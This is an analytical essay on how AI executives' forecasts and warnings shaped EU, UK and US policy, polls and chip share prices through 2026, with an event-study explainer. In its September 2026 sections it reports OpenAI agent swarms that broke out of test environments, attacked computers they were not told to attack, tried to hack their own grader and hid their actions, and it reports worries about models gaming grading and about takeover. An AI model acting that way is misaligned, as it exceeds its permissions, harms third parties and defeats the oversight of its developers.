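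"Next year" was 2026, so the forecast is nearly due. The signatories had stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*. Six months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, as The Decoder reported. AI has plainly approached human reasoning in mathematics, and in places surpassed it, though its judgment is harder to rate in work that is less easily checked. Von der Leyen's statement has therefore held up better than her critics expected, but they had a good point about the sourcing, because an official who repeats a company's forecasts without checking them will repeat the bad ones too.

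### What depended on the sentence?

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of about €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. Euronews (2025) reported that von der Leyen openly said her experience of one crisis after another had inspired it. In the May speech she had listed the pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine, the energy shock and a series of natural disasters. Any of these would have supported the case for flexibility, and cutting the AI sentence would not have weakened it much.

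Von der Leyen had announced her biggest sum for AI earlier, in Paris in February. Her InvestAI plan aimed to mobilize €200 billion, of which investors and industry had pledged €150 billion. She opened that speech with the "some expect" line, but she justified the money mainly by Europe's need for computing power and its strength in industrial uses of AI, and neither reason requires believing that human-level AI was a year away.

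The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan is a better candidate for influence. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) notes that the plan anticipates that the next generation of models could bring a leap toward AGI "matching human capabilities". In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), Kris Shrishak, who signed the open letter, and Abeba Birhane argue that the plan builds executives' speculation into policy. They also list the EU's aim of tripling its data center capacity within five to seven years among the downsides of enthusiasm for AI. The plan's passage on AGI shows that an expectation of AGI reached a policy document, but not that the data centers depended on that expectation, since the AI that people already use also needs them.

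So the disclosure is good evidence that lab leaders influenced one sentence of a speech, though officials may have compiled their list afterward. No published document shows that lab leaders changed the budget.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, later quoted von der Leyen's sentence in a paper on AI and jobs as a sign that progress had "caught even senior policymakers off guard". Negele and colleagues, some of whom work at the think tank, also quote it, but only to show what senior officials now believe. They based their own estimate, that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, on a review of forecasts and technical trends. The think tank's use is riskier because a civil servant who reads its paper might take von der Leyen's view as independent support for what Amodei and Altman say, when it was partly an echo of them.

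### The extinction statement of 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others. It was the statement that governments quoted most before 2026, although it contained no number.

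The sentence has no probability, date or mechanism, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as easily as someone who put it at 50%. This helped the organizers, who wanted a short text that would open up discussion and publicize how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. It also let politicians decide for themselves how large the risk was.

On May 24, six days before the statement was published, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met three of its signatories, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, in Downing Street. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The government had by then committed an initial £100 million to a taskforce on the most capable models. When the statement came out, Sunak told broadcasters he wanted people to be reassured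 that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

On June 7 Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The UK Government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions the experts' warning of the week before, talks among the G7 countries and the Downing Street meeting, and includes approving quotations from Hassabis and Amodei. Officials had probably begun planning before the warning appeared, because eight days is little time to conceive a summit and clear it with allies. The lab leaders' private conversations with Sunak may have mattered more than their signatures on the warning.

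Sunak remained careful about extinction itself. He opened London Tech Week that month and appeared there with Hassabis, who was then advising the government on AI. When asked whether there was an existential risk, Sunak first mentioned jobs and misuse, then "very significant risks that some would call existential", according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

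On June 12, 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that, according to scientists and experts, AI threatened humanity's existence as seriously as nuclear war did (*Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). They had said only that the two risks belonged on the same list of priorities, which does not imply that they are equally likely.

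Guterres also announced plans for a high-level advisory body on AI, according to Ghana News Agency's *UN chief says AI danger alarm bells 'are deafening'*, and launched it later that year. But he had called the press conference to present proposals about hate and lies on digital platforms, and he said generative AI must not distract from the damage those platforms were already doing. He probably used the extinction warning to win attention for a broader agenda.

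In September von der Leyen quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. She called for a global panel on AI like the one that assesses climate science (ANSA, 2023). The statement can't have prompted the EU's main AI law, the AI Act, because the Commission had proposed it in 2021.

### From the statement to Bletchley Park

Sunak gave the clearest account of his reasons on October 26, a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he read out the whole statement and then said that when so many of the biggest developers warned of these risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act".

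Sunak qualified this heavily, however. He said that losing control of AI completely was among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", that some experts thought it would never happen, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. He argued that governments should act anyway because the consequences would be so serious. He never gave a probability, and he didn't need one, because his measures were modest. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, proposed an international scientific report on AI, and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Justifying licensing or a pause would have required him to say much more about how likely the danger was.

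The summit met at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. The scientific report also went ahead, with Bengio as its chair, and became the *International AI Safety Report*.

Officials cited the extinction statement as a reason to act, which is stronger evidence of its influence than timing alone, but does not show that Sunak would have acted differently without it. He had already funded the taskforce and discussed existential threats with the three executives, and on the day of the speech his government published its own analysis of AI's risks, with an assessment by the intelligence agencies. The statement most likely gave him public backing for a plan already forming and made it easier to put extreme risks on the agenda. Cabinet papers from that May could settle whether it changed his decisions.

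### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20%. That September he said retraining had "real limits" and that the government would probably have to support people through the transition. He also suggested taxing AI companies, including by implication his own, as Windows Central reported.

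Losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could plausibly raise US unemployment to 10%, but 20% would require losses well beyond the jobs that Amodei named. The US labor force had about 170 million people in 2025, and roughly 4% of them were unemployed. Raising that rate to 10% would put about 10 million more people out of work, and raising it to 20% would put about 27 million more out of work. If those people had held half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, there would have to be about 20 million such jobs in the first case and 54 million in the second. The US has very roughly 100 million white-collar jobs of every level, so the second figure would make more than half of them entry-level. Even more jobs would have to be lost if some of the people who lost theirs found others.

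American legislators took up the forecast within months. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, cited Amodei by name. In October 2025 Sanders's committee staff published a report on AI and jobs that recommended a 32-hour working week and a tax on automation. In November Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off because of AI. Announcing the bill, Hawley said that "experts" projected unemployment of 10 to 20% within five years. Those figures came from Amodei, the chief executive of an AI company.

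The politicians clearly used the number, though it is less clear that they needed it. Sanders had argued for a shorter working week long before Amodei's interview, and Hawley was already one of the technology industry's fiercest critics in Congress. Amodei was an unusually good witness for both of them, because a company warning about its own product sounds like an admission. The reporting bill is also a sensible response, since it would collect the evidence needed to check a forecast that nobody can yet verify.

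Early labor evidence was mixed. Windows Central reported a 13% fall in entry-level white-collar jobs without citing a source. The figure almost certainly comes from an August 2025 study of US payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They found a narrower decline, of 13% relative to less exposed work, among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution looked at the whole labor market and found no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release.

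Both results can be true, because young people in a few occupations are too small a group to move national figures. The payroll study supports Amodei's view of who would be hurt first, but it is far from showing that half of the jobs will go. Other causes, such as higher interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies, may explain part of the fall. The forecast runs to May 2030 at the latest, and there is no agreed list of entry-level white-collar jobs to score it against.

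### Did officials defer too much?

Critics say that officials treated interested parties as neutral experts. Besides the von der Leyen example, Shrishak and Birhane cite a speech in which Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digital affairs, endorsed Huang and said, without offering evidence, that machines now surpassed humans in intelligence. The problem is most serious for the Commission, which enforces the AI Act against some of the companies whose leaders it cited. The open letter's signatories feared that repeating the companies' claims would make it harder for Commission staff to assess those claims critically.

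The obvious reply is that lab leaders had the best view of what was coming. Sunak pointed out in 2023 that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organizations developing it. Independent experts were not a safe alternative, since both specialists and superforecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The signatories complained that the executives' statements lacked "empirical evidence and formal proof", but no forecast of a new technology can meet that standard.

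This reply is much stronger for some claims than for others. In May 2025 Amodei and Altman had unreleased systems that gave them inside knowledge of what AI might do in 2026. Huang, who sells chips to the labs, had less of this knowledge and an equally large stake. But none of them had special knowledge of how many employers would stop hiring graduates. So officials had the best reason to listen to the labs about what AI might do in 2026, though that claim drew the angriest letter. They had much weaker grounds for treating Amodei's unemployment range as an expert projection.

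Governments can also listen to lab leaders and then check their claims. Sunak said that the companies should not be "marking their own homework", and he used their warnings to justify a public body that could test their models. Von der Leyen had similarly called at Bletchley for "a community of outstanding, independent scientists" with the resources to evaluate AI. Yet Euronews (2025) reported that four days before her budget speech, the European Commission was still looking for a lead scientific adviser on AI. At the end of that year, Negele and colleagues found that European institutions still had limited awareness of progress at the leading labs. The Commission's AI Office has also convened an Expert Forum on Frontier AI, whose members assess where the technology is heading and advise on Europe's response.

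## What followed the warnings of September 2026?

In September 2026, warnings that AI could kill everyone reached a mass audience, and American politicians had to respond. By early December there was a presidential task force, a bill to ban superintelligence and three other proposals to regulate the most advanced models. The warnings may explain some of this, but AI agents had also broken into real computer systems that summer, an election was weeks away when the warnings came, and many voters were already angry about jobs and electricity bills.

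### Five days in September

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made announcements about a week apart during the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computers. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon said that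 researchers who saw the dangers kept working because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), replied the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

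Other researchers agreed. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks of Anthropic said more senior employees were generally more concerned. This is one person's impression, but it fits the suspicion that executives who avoid percentages are more worried than they sound. Axios reported that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that Wednesday, wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without more robust alignment.

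At 10 a.m. on Saturday, September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details still needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down, neither of them a probability. One was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

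The other was the incident at OpenAI. A swarm of the company's agents had attacked computers they had no instructions to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and had tried to break into the system that graded their work. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same disregard for instructions could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

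That worry covers March to September 2027, but it would be hard to judge afterwards whether it was justified. If no such botnet appears, Amodei could say that the agents were capable of creating one and that better safeguards stopped them. Testing the agents' abilities on an isolated network would be more informative than waiting.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Supervisors already work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian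 ones. Amodei warned that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them.

He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well, but he was not asking companies to stop training models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones.

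### What was new

Hinton, Musk and Amodei had been giving probabilities of 10% or more for years. But Hubinger's figure was a stronger claim than Amodei's 25% because it covered only human extinction within ten years. Hubinger is also responsible for part of the work meant to prevent extinction, which made his admission that there was no plan unusually significant.

The request to slow down had precedents too. In June, Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government was slow, comparing it to Treebeard from *The Lord of the Rings*. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement dated July and signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

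In a new development in September, the heads of rival companies publicly agreed that progress should be slower. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, ranked Amodei's essay among the most forceful calls for urgent action by a leader of a major AI company. Musk had already called for a slowdown in an open letter he signed in March 2023, although Berkowitz wrote that he had not joined earlier calls. Altman's agreement was more surprising, since he had told senators in 2025 that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

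People sacrifice very little by posting on X. Altman also said that weekend that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That delay would be a real sacrifice if safety was the main reason for it. David Sacks, by then a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the warnings were an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to turn regulation to the companies' advantage.

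### How Washington responded

On September 3, before Coxon resigned, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called for a ban on superintelligence (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). Sanders hosted an expert briefing for other senators in the week after Amodei's essay, and he and Casar unveiled their bill on September 23.

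The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying their systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

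The ban would extend to "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Read literally, this might cover existing systems, since OpenAI's agents had tried that summer to hide what they were doing. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants a binding agreement between the US and China, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". The bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

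The Pentagon rejected the warnings almost at once. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, told a defense conference on September 10 that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of fears about unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could limit the harm, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). Michael had helped lead negotiations with Anthropic over the military's use of its models. The talks broke down when the company insisted on extra safeguards, and the two sides were now in court. The dispute gave him a reason to dismiss Anthropic's fears, but he could also have welcomed Coxon's post because it attacked the company.

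President Donald Trump's tone on AI went back and forth over the autumn. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Eight days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. On October 4 he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

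His administration did agree with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and its White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged companies to take measures similar to the embedded evaluators Amodei had proposed. Amodei describes both in his November essay.

As of December 4, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, and none was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government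 evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

### What did officials cite?

Officials' stated reasons are a better guide to influence than timing is, and the table sets out those they gave in September.

| Official and date | Position | Main reason given |
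|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, September 3 | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Companies are losing control of their technology |
| Sanders, September 9 | Will introduce the bill soon | AI's builders admit it could threaten humanity |
| Michael, September 10 | Rejects the warnings | They feed on a general fear of change |
| Trump, September 22 | Opposes international control | The US must beat China |
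| Sanders, September 23 | Publishes the bill with Casar | Leaders acknowledge they are losing control |
| Representative Ro Khanna, September 23 | Wants inspections and standards agreed with China | The public is deeply concerned |

None of these reasons is a probability of extinction. The builders' admission was useful to Sanders, and it would have been just as useful if Hubinger had said 2%. The number probably mattered more to journalists, who could put it in a headline, than to legislators.

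The incident at OpenAI most likely prompted the ban. In *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), published five days before Coxon's post, Senator Sanders made his case by describing how more than 1,000 agents had got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and hacked another company. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) also reported that the call followed a string of AI-powered cyberattacks. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic had also begun before the warnings.

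The incident also helps explain why people listened to Coxon when they had ignored others. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, suggests that it gave the public a concrete example of AI going rogue when many people were already worried about data centers and jobs. She thinks Coxon's confident tone and Hubinger's quick agreement also helped. Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days.

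The midterm elections in November gave politicians another motive. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". Possible presidential candidates also acted quickly. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI. The three proposals in Congress are some evidence that interest continued after the vote and so wasn't only a midterm tactic, although politicians hoping to run in 2028 still have reason to pursue the issue.

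Anger about jobs, power bills and data centers is harder to separate from fear of extinction, because the same politicians campaign on both. Sanders had been the first member of Congress to call for a moratorium on building data centers, and in June he had proposed taxing the stock of the largest AI companies. He would almost certainly have wanted strict rules in September even without the warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei.

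Lab leaders probably had more influence on the details. Amodei asked for embedded evaluators on September 12, and within three months the idea was in a White House accord and a government version of it was in a draft bill. Legislators could have borrowed the idea from banking without his help. Still, a specific request is easier to turn into legislation than an estimated 25% chance of disaster.

### Did the warnings change public opinion?

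Many Americans were already worried about AI before the warnings. In an April 2023 YouGov poll of more than 20,000 US adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults a broader question, and 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

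A poll by the AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute, reported in September 2026, found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase, Cappelletti reports. The poll can't be used to measure the effect of Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings, because the question wasn't about extinction and companies built many data centers during the year it covers. Measuring that effect would have required asking similar samples the same question about extinction in August and October.

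Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Biddle (2026) complained in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* that the technology industry was too busy with imaginary doomsday scenarios to notice a real danger between two nuclear powers.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the general version of this worry in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 participants in the US and the UK to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks, whichever headlines they read.

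This is good evidence that one fear doesn't simply push out another in a person's mind, but weaker evidence about politics or the press. The participants read a few headlines and could worry about as many things as they liked, while a Senate committee has limited time and a newspaper has one front page. Biddle's complaint is about how politicians and the press divide their attention, which Hoes and Gilardi did not measure.

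### Evidence instead of odds

Journalists criticized Coxon for offering no proof. Forlini wanted documents, examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, and proposals that regulators could act on. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and said spreading fear without specifics would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company.

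Coxon had made two claims that need different evidence. The first was that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. Within days, Hubinger and Marks confirmed that they and many of their colleagues believed this, which was evidence at least as direct as any leaked email. The second was that the companies were behaving irresponsibly. Here the critics had a strong point, because an outsider can't tell from a resignation post which decisions were reckless or what a careful company would have done.

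Coxon's decision to give up Anthropic shares shortly before a record share offering suggests that he was sincere, though he could still be mistaken. He told Axios that he had left about two months before the shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He had also seen less of Anthropic than some readers would have assumed. Fortune's headline referred to three years "at the lab", but he had spent most of that time at OpenAI and only about four months at Anthropic.

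Amodei's essay answered some of the objections by naming an incident that outside investigators had examined and proposing measures that a government could adopt. Evidence for his claim about faster progress came in November. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

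The incident and METR's estimate support the claims that agents sometimes attack systems nobody asked them to attack and that there may be little time to fix this. They don't show that extinction has a 10% chance of happening, but a government can act on the narrower claims without settling that question.

### November's warning and requests

In November, Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that he worries models are learning to game the grading, because developers train them by rewarding high scores rather than real help.

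Christiano's September statement had been conditional on someone building superintelligence without better alignment. This one had a deadline and no condition, but it gave no number. In 2023 he had put the chance of AI takeover at about 20%, without a three-year limit, and "high" could mean more or less than that. If no takeover has happened by late 2029, the forecast will be no easier to score than other warnings of catastrophe. The mechanism he described is easier to check, and OpenAI's agents had attacked their grader a few months earlier. As a member of OpenAI's board, Christiano can also do more about it than most people.

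On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". This is consistent with his estimate of 10 to 25% if that estimate includes a substantial chance that people choose badly. In that case, he should lower it if governments adopt the rules he wants, and listeners could hold him to that.

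Amodei asked for legislation with five elements. The first three would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training or internally using a new frontier model, submit to testing by government agencies or licensed organizations, and admit embedded evaluators. The fourth, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The fifth, pacing the frontier, would bar companies from training or deploying models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

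He also wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*) and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both positions (2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The first clearly departs from the draft federal bill leaked from Anthropic, which would have overridden much state law, and is hard to explain as an attempt to secure convenient rules.

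Anthropic also took some steps on its own, which partly answers Sacks's dare. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, said Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

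The delay may hurt Anthropic more than it slows AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If a 60-to-90-day waiting period applied to every improvement from January 2027, he expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland supports the waiting period but doesn't think it is enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

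## Do share prices move when leaders speak?

Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on November 30, the day Amodei announced the training delay. In September, chipmakers' shares fell almost 6% on the first trading day after he called for slower development. Investors may have been reacting to what he wrote, but the timing alone is weak evidence of that, because AI companies' shares moved by several percent on many days that autumn, sometimes for no clear reason.

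### How an event study works

Economists use an event study to separate the effect of an announcement from everything else that moves a share price. They first measure how the share usually moves with the market, often over about 120 trading days before the announcement. This gives the return they would have expected on the day, given what the market did. The abnormal return is what remains:

Abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

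R is the percentage change in the share price on the day, and M is the percentage change in the market. β is how much the share price usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is the share price's average daily change when the market is flat, which is normally close to zero.

Suppose a chipmaker's stock has a β of 1.5 and an α of zero. On the day of an announcement, the market falls 1% and the stock falls 6%. The expected return is −1.5%, so the abnormal return is −4.5%.

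Whether a fall of 4.5% is unusual depends on how much the share moves on ordinary days for reasons unrelated to the market. If those moves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a fall at least this large would happen by chance on about one day in 700. If the standard deviation is 3 points, it would happen on about one day in 15, and the announcement may not have caused it.

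The method also requires a surprise with a known date. If investors already expected the announcement, the price will have moved earlier. If other important news came out on the same day, the abnormal return combines both effects, and no formula can separate them for a single company on a single day.

### Two warnings in one week

Two very different warnings from AI insiders in September 2026 allow a rough comparison. Hubinger gave his extinction estimate on September 9, and Amodei called for slower development on September 12.

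Analysts said the first warning hardly interested investors. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* reports that Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" when asked about the AI apocalypse, and said the end of civilization didn't generally come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on revenue. If anything, the danger favored the companies, since businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI.

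Other investors worried about more ordinary consequences. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried far more about an operational or security failure than about extinction. He cited CrowdStrike, a security company that lost much of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. Paul Kedrosky, another investor, said some people feared that talk of doom would prompt the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute other shareholders.

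These opinions from a few professionals are weaker evidence than a measured abnormal return. Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares that could have fallen that week. Investors in chipmakers were also weighing other news, including a report of high inflation on the Friday.

The second warning came on a Saturday. On Monday, September 14, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies listed in the US, closed 5.86% lower, consistent with the widely reported 5.9%. Every company in the index fell, according to a Chinese market report, 金融界's *费城半导体指数一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026). The table also includes figures from the Associated Press, in Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), and from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

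| Shares | Change on September 14 | What slower AI development could mean for them |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.9% | Fewer chips sold |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | Fewer chips sold |
| SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% | A less valuable stake |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | −2% | Slower growth in its AI business |
| Communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta | +2.8% | Less spending on data centers |
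| Adobe, Intuit and Autodesk | +5.3%, +5.5% and +7.8% | More time before AI products compete with theirs |
| S&P 500, the broad US market | −0.5% | Mixed |

If the chip index usually moves twice as much as the S&P 500, which is plausible, its expected return that day was about −1% and its abnormal return was about −4.9%. The true abnormal return might be slightly different because Nvidia and other chipmakers make up a large part of the S&P 500.

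A fall of that size was less unusual in 2026 than in a calmer year. Headlines on the site of the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, which published *费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点* (2026), show the PHLX Semiconductor Index down 7% at one point on July 7 and 6% at one point on August 18. In October the index lost more than 11% in a week when investors were focused on the cost of financing AI, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026).

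Markets also had other bad news on September 14. Fighting in the Middle East had put an important Saudi pipeline out of service, and oil came close to $110 a barrel that morning. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time in nearly three years. Xinhua reported that traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise interest rates that Wednesday. Altman had also postponed OpenAI's share sale that weekend, so nobody can tell how much of SoftBank's 10.7% fall came from the delay and how much from his support for a slowdown.

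The pattern across companies is better evidence of what caused the fall than its size is. Expensive oil and higher interest rates hurt most companies, and rising rates usually hurt software companies in particular. Yet software shares rose, and more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. A slowdown in AI, unlike an oil shock, would produce roughly this split between winners and losers.

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the division in Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). While AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centers to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop building and collect the returns on what they already have, but their chip suppliers would lose those sales. Amazon's cash flow surged in the same way when it cut back on building warehouses after the pandemic. On Monday morning Alphabet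 was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%. Amazon fit the pattern less well, falling about 1.6%, but the chipmakers fell much more.

Cybersecurity shares also rose against the market in early trading, according to another 每日经济新闻 headline. Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents would be a reason to spend more on security, but cybersecurity shares may have risen along with those of other software companies.

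### The recovery

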